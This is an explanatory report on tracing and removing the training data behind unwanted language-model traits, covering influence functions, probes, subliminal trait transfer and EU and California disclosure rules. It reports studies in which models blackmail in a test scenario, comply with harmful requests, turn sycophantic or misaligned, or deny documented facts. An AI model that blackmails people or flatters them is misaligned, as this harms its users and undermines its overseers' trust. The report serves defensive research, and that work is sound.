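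The choice of questions mattered little, since scores based on half of them gave similar results on the full set. The choice of model mattered more. When the researchers ranked the car-advice examples with other models, most pairs of rankings had correlations between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and education advice, some correlations were negative. Rankings from different seeds of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, far higher than in the arithmetic experiments, perhaps because every fine-tuning run began from the same trained model. Another model's scores still helped in most cases, but OLMo's own scores were better for filtering OLMo's data. A company that ranks its data once with a small model should expect a weaker effect on its main model.

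EK-FAC was only slightly better than gradient similarity in these tests. It did no better than chance in the *MAGIC* experiments, but the task there was much harder. Predicting how a random 1% of the data affects one model's loss on one question requires accurate scores for ordinary examples. The tests here only involved separating the best fifth from the worst over twelve runs and 44 questions, which works as long as the errors average out.

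Kowal and colleagues ran similar tests on datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half were bad, such as wrong medical advice, insecure code or faulty mathematics. For the "evil" trait in Qwen2.5-7B, their method outperformed ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the highest-scoring 10% to 20% of examples could make the model more "evil" than training on the full mixture.

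They also derived two faster methods by replacing parts of the formula with the identity matrix. Projection difference measures how much further a training response points along the trait's direction than the model's own response to the same prompt. The vector filter uses only the training response. For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, projection difference took 142, and the full method took 1,170 plus the time needed to prepare the Hessian. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the faulty mathematics, where the bad data look nothing like the trait.

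The vector filter did best on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations that volunteers wrote. Training Qwen2-7B on the full English set raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that the filter ranked safest produced the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. The safety gain is small in absolute terms because even the unfiltered model rarely showed the trait.

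### Tracing an unwanted change in OLMo 2

In most attribution experiments, researchers plant bad data and then look for it. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Xiao and Aranguri (2026), instead examines a problem that arose by accident. After DPO, the open model OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests that it had refused after SFT. The 32B model changed in the same way.

The method compares patterns of activity inside the SFT model. For each of 150 prompts on which the two versions behaved differently, the researchers subtracted the activity for the refusal from the activity for the compliant answer. They averaged these differences and called the result a probe. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, they subtracted the activity for the rejected response from the activity for the preferred one, then ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the probe.

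In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with an objectionable request and the rejected one refused. OLMo 2's developers had used GPT-4o to score candidate responses and preferred the highest-scoring one, so nobody had deliberately rewarded such compliance. At the other end of the ranking, the preferred responses were refusals, so the dataset pushed the model both toward and away from compliance.

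Goodfire then changed the data and repeated DPO, testing each model on 120 prompts from real conversations.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% |

Removing a pair sets its weight to 0. Swapping its labels sets the weight to −1 at the start of DPO, when the two orders give equal and opposite updates. An influence function would therefore predict that swapping has twice the effect of removal. The actual gain from swapping instead of removing was much smaller, as it had to be, because no reduction can exceed 100%.

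Removing pairs had no noticeable effect on mathematics or following instructions. Swapping labels slightly lowered the mathematics score, and both changes made the model a little more likely to refuse harmless requests. Removing four source models is also imprecise. If all 20 contributed equally, it would discard more than a third of the pairs. Each ranking method the researchers tried also picked a different set of four.

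### Finding biased labels in human feedback

Influence functions can also be applied to a reward model, before the assistant learns from it. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) took 15,000 comparisons of helpfulness and flipped some labels to imitate biased annotators. They flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses in one version and 4.17% to favour sycophantic responses in another. The behaviour φ was the reward model's loss on separate comparisons without the bias, so a label with a positive influence made the reward model worse on those comparisons.

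Influence functions scored a flipped label higher than an unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% of the time for sycophancy. Other statistical methods reached about 60%, and guessing would reach 50%. Sycophancy is harder to detect because it depends on what the user believes.

The method also found errors in the original labels. When people checked the 100 comparisons it ranked most harmful for length, they judged 47 mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 tied. In a random 100, they judged 13 mislabelled. Deleting the top 100 would also remove the 38 correct labels, so the ranking works better as a list for people to review.

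To make the calculation practical, Min and colleagues compressed each comparison's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Processing 100,000 comparisons took 11.1 hours, and calculating the influences then took 92 seconds. An earlier method took 28.8 hours.

They also used influence scores to correct an annotator's priorities in a simulation. A simulated expert and non-expert gave different weights to correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Adjusting the non-expert's weights according to the scores raised agreement with the expert's labels by 15.8%. The simulated annotators agreed on how correct or verbose each response was, but real annotators might not.

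The method depends heavily on the comparison set. As few as 50 examples were enough, but the detection figure for length fell from 80% to 62% when the set came from a different dataset. The set also defines what counts as bias. An annotator who sincerely prefers detailed answers looks biased if the set rewards concise ones, and a political minority would look biased if the majority had labelled the set. As with reliability weighting, the method can identify disagreement with a chosen standard, but someone still has to justify the standard.

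### Is a simple AI judge good enough?

A developer could skip the gradients and ask another model which examples look harmful. Three of these projects tried it.

| Study and task | Attribution | AI judge or classifier |
|---|---|---|
| *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*: misalignment after removing the top or bottom fifth | About 40% or almost 55% | No significant change, or about 47% |
| Goodfire: removing the top 30,000 pairs | 63% less harmful compliance with the probe | A smaller reduction |
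| Goodfire: smallest removal tested | Probe behind the judge, gradient method ahead of the probe | Ahead of the probe |
| Min and colleagues: finding flipped labels, with equal false alarms | 5.3% better than GPT-4o for length, 14.8% for sycophancy | Lower detection rate |

Attribution usually outperformed the judge, though some of these tests put the judge at a disadvantage. In the bad-advice experiment, every example was harmful, so WildGuard, a safety classifier, had to rank examples by degree of harm, which its developers had not designed it to do. When half of the advice was good, WildGuard separated good from bad almost perfectly, scoring 0.9998 to EK-FAC's 0.9171. Filtering with EK-FAC still changed misalignment slightly more. Min and colleagues asked GPT-4o only which response was more helpful, without describing the bias they were looking for. Current models are also much stronger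 than the judges in these experiments.

Which method is cheapest depends on whether the developer already has a probe. Goodfire spent about $30 on computing to rank all the OLMo 2 pairs with the probe, $320 with a gradient method and $500 with GPT-5-mini as the judge. The $30 leaves out the cost of building the probe. For that, Goodfire had Grok 4 generate 8,000 prompts, sampled 100 answers to each of two forms of every prompt from each of two versions of OLMo 2, and had GPT-5-mini score all 3.2 million answers, more than four times as many as it scored to rank the whole dataset. A smaller search might have been enough, and one probe can serve many datasets, but for a single investigation the judge could well be cheaper.

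A judge also needs no access to the model's parameters, and it can give reasons that a person can check. It is least likely to help when the responsible data don't resemble the behaviour they cause. For example, Kowal and colleagues found that wrong answers to school mathematics problems could make a model more "evil". A judge looking for malice may not flag such answers, but they found that gradient-based scores could still pick them out.

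## Why does removing or reweighting the identified examples often fail?

The probe method that traced harmful compliance in OLMo 2 to its preference data doesn't work on every behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that using the method to remove 60,000 preference pairs, twice as many as Goodfire removed, did not make the model less sycophantic. In other experiments from 2026, researchers deleted or reweighted the examples that seemed responsible for a trait and found after retraining that the trait had barely changed. Keeping the prompts but replacing their responses worked much better.

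### Removing examples from OLMo 3's training data

Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried to remove seven habits from OLMo 3:

- using bold type
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling distressed users that their feelings are valid
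- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

To limit the compute needed for retraining, they used 1% of the SFT data, about 25,000 examples, and trained only a low-rank adapter, a small set of parameters added to the 7B model. For each habit, they ranked every example with four methods: EK-FAC, a probe, a comparison of the model's internal activity before and after SFT, and an AI judge. They then removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained, and compared the result with that of removing the same number of examples at random.

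For most habits, no method did significantly better than random removal; refusal was the exception. A probe also seemed to reduce talk of ethical frameworks, but in that run training had barely turned the model into an assistant, so all the other habits were weak too.

Only about 0.2% of the examples, some 50 in all, contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing the 2,500 top-ranked examples did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. Rosser and Lee also tried removing more and more examples to reduce the model's habit of presenting both sides. The habit weakened, but no faster when the judge chose the examples than when they were chosen at random.

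They then trained the model on coding problems alone. It still leaned liberal and presented both sides of issues. It used bold type and validated feelings less often, and refusals did not increase. Refusals returned when the researchers mixed in the examples most associated with refusal. Refusal therefore seems to depend on particular examples, while several of the other habits can arise from unrelated data.

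Removing every bold marker from the training examples did not reduce the share of answers that used bold type. This result is surprising enough to need replication before anyone relies on it.

Removing or reweighting examples may fail because the methods can't find the ones responsible for the behavior. To test this, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model.

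| Method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random removal | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Comparison of internal activity | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| AI judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The judge and the probe can find plainly bad data, so their failure on ordinary habits is informative. EK-FAC's failure is less informative, because it barely beat random removal even on the plainly bad data.

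The control was also an easier test, because each method could delete half the dataset. If a perfect method had deleted only 10%, 4,800 of the remaining 10,800 examples (44%) would still have been risky, and the model might well have stayed misaligned. The control shows that the methods can find bad data, but not that removing a tenth of the data would have been enough.

The main experiment also has limits. The model from its reduced training run gave usable assistant answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3 model. The experiment used 100 test questions per habit, so it could have missed small effects. Filtering might also have a different effect in a full-scale run, with a hundred times as much data and no adapter.

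### Replacing responses in Gemini's training data

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* that Gemini models that had gone through SFT alone behaved much like the production versions on a range of safety tests. This gave the team a practical reason to study SFT data. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), Google DeepMind looked for the source of three traits in Gemini 3 Flash: doubting that the year was 2026, resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario, and expressing negative emotion when a user kept telling it that it was wrong.

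The researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and varied which model wrote the responses. They fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, the fine-tuned model doubted the date and used blackmail. Both traits were largely absent when the model was trained on Olmo 3's original responses, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, or on responses from two other models.

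Next, the researchers singled out the 734 of 10,000 prompts for which Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date. Using Olmo's responses for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed the doubts about the date, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. Using Gemini's responses for those prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce the doubts. The researchers found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that led to roleplay. They suspect that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays a role, though it would be hard to guess from a blackmail test that roleplay data mattered.

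A trait can also have several sources. Blackmail also increased when the researchers used Gemini's responses to just 89 safety-dataset prompts that one of the two models had refused. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when they switched to Olmo's prompts and hardly depended on which model wrote the responses.

*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) largely reproduced the blackmail result with open models. Gemma 4 31B, which used blackmail nearly every time in the test, wrote responses to 20,000 prompts. Training on these responses raised Nemotron 3 Super's blackmail rate from 4.7% to 25.8%. Deleting the 844 roleplay prompts left the rate at 26.2%, but replacing the responses to those prompts with ones from Qwen3.5-9B, which rarely used blackmail, cut it to 8.7%. Two smaller models almost never used blackmail after similar training, though one was probably too weak to follow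 the scenario.

### Doubling, deleting and rewriting the same examples

The Gemini team chose its groups of prompts by guesswork. Luo and colleagues used influence functions to choose examples, then compared three ways of changing them. They mainly tested abstention, which is when a model declines to answer a question that has no known answer or has a false premise.

They trained four models on 64,000 examples from the Tulu 3 data. For each model, they picked the 1,600 examples (2.5%) that EK-FAC ranked as most helpful to abstention and the 1,600 it ranked as most harmful. They doubled each group's weight, deleted the group, or kept its prompts and replaced the responses with stock phrases that either declined to answer or promised to comply. Every run presented the data in the same order.

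Doubling or deleting the identified examples had unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and did not reliably beat making the same changes to random examples. Using other weights did not help, and neither did changing 800 or 3,200 examples instead of 1,600. Rewriting the examples moved abstention in the intended direction, and the effect generally grew with the number of examples rewritten. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions after examples were rewritten to encourage abstention.

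| Model | No rewriting | Random examples | Most helpful examples | Most harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

In all four models, rewriting the examples that EK-FAC identified worked better than rewriting random ones. The influence scores were therefore useful for finding which examples to change, even though reweighting, the intervention they directly describe, didn't work.

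The comparison favours rewriting because rewriting adds up to 1,600 new abstentions drawn from 80 templates, while doubling and deletion can only use the responses already in the data. But in Qwen3.5-2B, rewriting the most harmful examples lowered the share of abstentions that were justified from 74.6% to 63.8%.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment for safety refusals in OLMo2-7B. On one set of harmful prompts, the model's safety score started at 0.792. Doubling or deleting examples left it between 0.763 and 0.793, whether they were chosen by influence score or at random. Rewriting the most helpful examples as refusals raised it to 0.880. Rewriting examples as compliant responses lowered it to 0.334 for the most helpful examples and 0.471 for the most harmful. But doing the same to random examples lowered it to 0.346, so the drop on this test came mostly from the new responses rather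 than from the choice of examples.

### Is the influence estimate at fault?

Deleting examples is a much larger change than the tiny reweighting that influence functions describe, but this mismatch probably explains only a small part of the failures. In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, the prediction was still close after 5% of the data was removed. Luo and colleagues changed only 2.5%, and their smaller interventions did no better.

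Errors in the estimate seem to matter more than the size of the change. In Ilyas and Engstrom's test, the exact method succeeded on the same removals where EK-FAC failed, so only EK-FAC's approximations can explain the difference.

Gradient methods may also match examples by format rather than content. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote five sets of test questions in seven answer formats, such as true or false, multiple choice and structured data. When examples from different tests shared a type of format, their gradients had a cosine similarity near 0.4 after a correction for noise. The same questions in different types of format had a similarity near zero. A gradient search for the training examples behind a political opinion that a model gives on a multiple-choice test might therefore return other multiple-choice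 questions. Kim and colleagues measured plain gradient similarity, so EK-FAC, which also uses curvature, may be less affected.

Neither problem can explain why the judge and the probe failed on OLMo 3's habits, because those two methods don't use gradients or estimate the effect of a change in weight.

### Redundant examples

Many examples may teach the same thing, so the ones left after filtering are still enough to teach it. The clearest evidence comes from *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, where training on a random twentieth of the data was enough to misalign the model.

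The formula for weighted frequencies shows why replacing responses can work when deletion doesn't. Suppose that a fraction s of the responses to one kind of prompt show a trait, and that a developer picks out some of these, amounting to a fraction d of all the responses. The share that shows the trait afterwards is

- after doubling their weight: (s + d)/(1 + d)
- after deletion: (s − d)/(1 − d)
- after replacement with responses that lack the trait: s − d

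If every response shows the trait, doubling or deleting examples leaves the share of responses with the trait at 100%, however many examples the developer chooses. Replacing a tenth of the responses with ones that lack the trait lowers the share to 90%. If only 10% of the responses show the trait and the developer targets half of those, deletion lowers the share to 5.3% and replacement lowers it to 5%. Deletion therefore works almost as well as replacement when most of the remaining responses lack the trait, but fails when nearly all of them have it.

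The same arithmetic fits the abstention results. If 10% of the responses to similar questions abstain, deleting 5% of those responses, all of them ordinary answers, raises the share of abstentions only to 10.5%, while rewriting the same answers as abstentions raises it to 15%.

When a developer deletes every prompt of one kind, the formula can't be used to predict the result, because no responses to those prompts remain to count. The model instead generalises from the rest of its training. In the Gemini experiment, the rest was Gemini's responses to other prompts, which may be why dropping the date prompts changed so little. When Google DeepMind replaced a random share of Olmo's responses with Gemini's instead, doubts about the date grew smoothly with that share.

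Redundancy among examples that visibly show a trait can't explain every failure. A cut of 2,500 examples was large enough to include all 50 or so that mention valid feelings, and coding problems contain few political opinions. Some of OLMo 3's habits must come from examples that don't visibly show them, or from training before SFT.

### Traits from before SFT, and traits that arrive together

Rosser and Lee favour the second possibility. Before SFT, OLMo 3 is mid-trained on 100 billion tokens that include reasoning and instruction data. Some of it comes from Tulu 3, which also supplied some of the SFT data. The model may therefore have already learned to behave as an assistant, and SFT may mainly make it do so more consistently.

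Several tests support this explanation. When the researchers began the unfinished model's reasoning with the word "Okay", its habits moved towards those of the fine-tuned model, and for some habits the gap closed entirely. Refusals did not increase, which fits the finding that refusal was the one habit they could filter out. When they started from the model before mid-training, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings. That improvement is weak evidence, though, because models that showed less of a habit often gave worse answers in general.

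The Gemini results rule out pretraining as the sole cause of two traits. The same pretrained model doubted the date and used blackmail after training on one set of responses but not after training on others.

Models may also learn traits in bundles. On this view, pretraining teaches a model many possible characters, and SFT provides evidence about which one it should play. A tidy solution to a coding problem may suggest a familiar kind of assistant that also presents both sides of an issue and leans liberal. Deleting the examples of one trait would then achieve little, because the rest of the data still suggests the same character. Both this explanation and the previous one can be true, since the previous one concerns when the model learned the traits, not why they appear together.

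Some evidence suggests that related traits transfer together. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), student models trained on number sequences from a teacher model with a favourite colour often came to prefer the same colour or a similar one.

A single character can't explain all the results, however. Coding data brought out several of OLMo 3's habits but not its refusals, and Gemini's three traits responded differently to the same changes in data. Conmy also tested whether a student model expressed negative emotion because it identified as Gemma, a model known for that trait. Removing every response that mentioned Gemma, Google or related names stopped the student from identifying as Gemma but did not reduce the negative emotion it expressed. If traits do come in bundles, the traits in a bundle are less closely linked than those of a single named character would be.

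### Traits inherited from the teacher

Much post-training data now comes from other models. A developer who deletes the responses that show a trait still trains on the same teacher model's other responses, and these may carry the trait in a form that a filter can't detect.

In the censorship experiment in Conmy's study, Qwen3.5-9B, which often denies facts that the Chinese government disputes, wrote responses to 20,000 general prompts. A classifier found only four that touched on sensitive Chinese topics. After training on the rest, Llama 3.2 3B denied about 35% of the documented facts in a test, up from about 1% before training. Other political content in the data may have contributed, so the result doesn't prove that neutral text carried the trait.

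Neutral text can pass a trait from one model to another in some conditions, an effect called subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the usual method. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls, then have it write number sequences or continue chess games. They remove any reference to owls and train a student, built from the same original model, on what remains. Subliminal learning has occurred if the student then likes owls more.

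Blocking one route from teacher to student may not be enough. In *A balloon effect* (2026), researchers fixed every number after the first three in each sequence, so the teacher controlled only features such as commas, spacing and length. The students' preferences still depended on which teacher had written the sequences.

Strict subliminal learning probably didn't cause the Gemini and Nemotron results, because it rarely occurs when teacher and student start from different models. Faint traces of the trait are a more ordinary explanation. In the experiment on negative emotion, Conmy used a judge to remove 1,011 of the 20,000 responses, including any with even the mildest negative emotion. Combining several passes of the judge removed 1,988, but lowered the student's average score only from 0.68 to 0.63 on a 10-point scale, which is within the variation between runs. Nearly all the extra responses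 had scored at most 2 out of 10, so the filter was already near the limit of what a judge can detect.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) raises the possibility that no individual example is responsible. Training on a teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, and models with similar parameters may share behaviour that the training text never expresses. Filtering might also introduce a signal. In one case the filter removed 84% of a biased teacher's outputs, so which prompts remained might have encoded the bias. But such a signal can't be necessary for the transfer, since larger models inherited the trait even when the filter kept most of the data.

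Inheritance could also explain some of the OLMo 3 results. The same two models wrote the responses in its training data to both coding problems and requests for advice, so a model trained only on the code is still trained on their writing. Replacing those responses with another model's would have tested this directly, but Rosser and Lee did not do so.

### When changing weights does work

The successful cases have features that these failures lack. Goodfire reduced a narrow behaviour, in which OLMo 2 complied with a harmful request only when it came with an instruction about form, such as a word limit. The preference data also contained pairs that rewarded refusal, and these stayed in place when pairs that rewarded compliance were removed. Kowal and colleagues had to discard 95% of a dataset to get their result, a far larger cut than the ones that failed on OLMo 3.

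Filtering also works when a model can't learn the same thing from the remaining data. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, compared removing the sentences ranked highest by influence functions with removing random sentences. Removing the top-ranked sentences lowered accuracy more in all 75 pairs of models. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes removing text about biological weapons risks from pretraining data. The filtered models still knew noticeably less about the subject after further training on 300 million tokens of relevant papers. A model can apparently pick up an assistant's manner from almost anything an assistant writes, whereas it can't easily infer a technical fact from unrelated text.

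Reweighting therefore has a large effect when the data contain competing responses to similar prompts, as in the experiments on political opinions, where every question had two opposing answers, but it has little effect when nearly all the examples favor the same behavior or the model already has the trait. In those cases a developer has to supply a different response. Conmy did this for censorship by adding 660 questions about China, about 3% of the enlarged dataset. When Qwen answered them, the student denied 48% of the facts in the test. When a more honest model answered the same questions, the student denied about 5%.

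Replacing responses has worked on only a handful of traits, all of them easy to define: blackmail, doubts about the date, abstention, refusal and the denial of particular facts. A developer has to know which prompts to change and what a better response would be, which is harder for a political leaning that shows up after training on code.

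## What is disclosed about weights today, and what would a full record contain?

Replacing the training responses behind a trait requires knowing which prompts the data contained and who wrote the answers. People outside the company that trained the model rarely know either, and almost never know how much weight each source was given. Laws in Europe and California now require developers to publish some information about their training data, but not how they weighted it.

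### What developers must publish

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude, to publish a summary of their training content. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment, but it doesn't have to give the "exact mix and composition of data sources". For text, developers tick one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Adding a post-training mixture the size of Jais 3's (40.8 billion tokens) would rarely change which box applies.

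The Commission's reason is trade secrecy. To protect how developers curate data and train models, it asked for specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights under EU law. This makes sense for copyright, because a novelist who wants to know whether a model was trained on her books needs to see the sources but not their weights. But the Commission also says the summary should serve non-discrimination, cultural diversity and scientific research, and a list of sources without their shares of the data does little for those purposes. For example, a list of languages can include Basque whether it supplied 5% of the tokens or 0.005%.

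The rule for naming public datasets also leaves out most post-training data. Developers must name a public dataset if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its kind used in training. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 300 billion tokens, about seven times the whole Jais 3 post-training mixture. The rule covers more post-training data when a company fine-tunes someone else's model, because the company reports only the data it added, and 3% of that is a much smaller amount.

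Three other parts of the form concern post-training. Developers must name the commercially available models that generated their synthetic data, which includes AI feedback in reinforcement learning. This may be the most informative entry for anyone interested in values, given the evidence that student models inherit traits from their teachers. Developers report human labels and human feedback under "other sources", where a short description is enough. They must also describe how they remove illegal content, but not how they select data for other purposes. A filter like Olmo 3's, which removed reasoning that reflected Chinese political values, would not have to appear there.

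California's AB 2013 requires high-level summaries of training data, which must include the sources and owners of datasets and the number and types of data points, according to Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic gave broad descriptions without details about particular datasets. The law's future is uncertain. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that xAI, in an appeal, asked a federal court on November 18 to stop California from enforcing the law against the company. The court had not published a decision by November 28.

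### What regulators can ask to see

European regulators can get more information than the public can. The AI Act's *Annex XI* lists what developers must document, including their "key design choices" and the reasons for them, the goal that training optimises for, and how they obtained and selected the data. Developers of the most powerful models, which the law classes as posing systemic risk, must also describe in detail their measures for alignment and fine-tuning.

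The Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form* has a field with a recommended length for most items on this list. The code is voluntary, but developers who don't follow it must show that they comply in some other way.

| Item | What it covers | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Large public datasets, some teacher models, total size in broad ranges | Everyone |
| Training process | Main stages, key choices, what the model optimises for (400 words) | AI Office and national authorities |
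| Decision rationale | How and why developers made key choices (200 words) | AI Office and national authorities |
| Data selection | How developers chose, annotated and generated data (300 words) | AI Office and national authorities |
| Number of data points | One total each for training, testing and validation | AI Office, to two significant figures; national authorities, to one |
| Data curation | Cleaning, filtering and augmentation (300 words) | Both, and companies that build on the model |

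"Key design choices" could include weights. A domain mixture is surely a design choice, and the form's sample answer describes a model trained on human preferences "for 10 epochs", which is a kind of weight. But the form has no field for the share of each source, so a developer could complete it without giving any shares. The 138 sampling weights behind Jais 3 would also be hard to fit into 400 words.

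The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could still ask for more information. Under the Code of Practice's *Transparency Chapter*, developers who signed the code must supply it when the office needs it for its work. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and the officials who receive the answers must keep them confidential. Developers keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model's release, so a regulator could compare them, but only for facts that the developer wrote down.

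The European Commission can also amend Annex XI as technology develops, according to the current text on its *Article 53* page, so it could add a field for weights without a new law. The same article exempts most open models from the technical documentation, though not from the public summary. The exemption doesn't cover open models with systemic risk.

Enforcement began in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the AI Office's first formal requests to August 24. The EU's technology commissioner told Euractiv that they concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

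### What developers have published

Compliance started slowly. Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) that no meaningful summaries existed for GPT-5, Gemini 3 or Mistral's latest models. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz report in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) that a January search found five documents, none of them from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

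They graded the five on 242 criteria, scoring each 0, 0.5 or 1, weighting it by importance, and combining the results into one percentage for transparency and another for usefulness. The summary for Apertus, an open Swiss model family, scored 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. A document for Microsoft's Phi-4, which may not have been meant as an official summary, scored 33.3% and 24.5%. Its answer to a question about data sources was that Microsoft follows the laws on personal information.

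Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. In early August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) described most of them as too vague to act on. Developers wrote that they "may use" a filter, or published one document for a whole family of differently trained models. The lab's scoreboard, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now covers 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but lack one. GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 has a C and a D+. Small open projects mostly get As and Bs.

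These grades measure how well a developer has filled in the form. Only 28 of the 242 criteria concern synthetic and other data, where most post-training data would appear. Developers aren't asked for weights, so a summary can get top marks without giving any. Three summaries show how little information the form provides: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Apertus 1.5.

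| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text used in training | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
| Models that wrote synthetic data | GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, plus unnamed models | Types of model only | Synthetic data used, no details |
| Human-made post-training data | Two sentences about staff, vendors and professionals | "Preference data", no amounts | None described |
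| Share of each source | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Explicit loss weights | Not given | Not given | Zero for about one pretraining token in 50 |

The zero weight in the last row is meant to stop Apertus from memorising long passages. Its developers disclosed it in an optional field for other information about data processing. The weight is unrelated to values, but the disclosure shows that a developer can state a loss weight in one sentence.

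Anthropic adds in a separate notice that human reviewers judge responses on criteria such as quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. This list doesn't show how a reviewer should choose when the more helpful answer is less safe. In the section of its summary meant for human labels, Anthropic lists only physical texts as a source. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) scores the summary's entries on synthetic and other data at 51% for transparency and 41% for usefulness.

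The open projects' main advantage is what they publish outside the official form. The Swiss National AI Institute has published the code that prepared the post-training data for the first version of Apertus and promises the same for version 1.5. Olmo 3 isn't on the scoreboard, but its paper gives the proportions of its mixtures and, as described earlier, some candid reasons for them. With public data and code, an outsider can calculate effective shares that the developer never reported. Even then, the decisive number may be in a table caption, as it was for the tripled tool-use data in Olmo Hybrid.

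### A record for supervised fine-tuning

Existing documentation standards are a good base for a full record. A datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, records a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, and cleaning. CrowdWorkSheets, a later format for annotated data, adds who the annotators were and what conditions they worked under. But these formats describe datasets, and weights are set for each training run. The same safety dataset can supply 1% of one run and 28% of another, so each run needs its own record of weights.

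Here is one for an invented SFT run that averages its loss over all response tokens.

| Source | Examples | Response tokens per example | Passes | Loss weight | Weighted tokens | Effective share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 100,000 | 400 | 1 | 1 | 40 million | 20% |
| Mathematics | 40,000 | 1,500 | 2 | 1 | 120 million | 60% |
| Coding | 30,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 30 million | 15% |
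| Safety | 20,000 | 125 | 2 | 2 | 10 million | 5% |

Safety data make up 10.5% of the examples but 5% of the training signal. That 5% would fall to 1.3% if the developer gave the safety data one pass and no extra weight, and changed nothing else. If the developer instead averaged within each response first, token counts would no longer affect the share, and it would be 27.6%, the same as for mathematics. The ledger therefore has to state the averaging rule.

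The figures should also come from logs of the data used in training, not from the configuration file. In the run described earlier, where a small source ran out, a configured 10% became about 0.1%.

For sensitive subjects, the ledger needs a second level that records the mix of answers to similar prompts, because effective share alone would miss it. Suppose 16,000 of the safety examples refuse harmful requests, averaging 75 tokens, and 4,000 give helpful answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous, averaging 325 tokens. Refusals then make up 80% of the examples but only 48% of the tokens, so reporting the token figure would make the data look balanced. The 80% figure is the better guide to how often the model will refuse, because the start of a response determines whether it is a refusal.

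A full record would also name the person or model that wrote each source. One student model came to deny facts about China after training on Qwen3.5-9B's answers to general prompts, so it would be worth recording that Qwen3.5-9B wrote a source even when the source is coding data.

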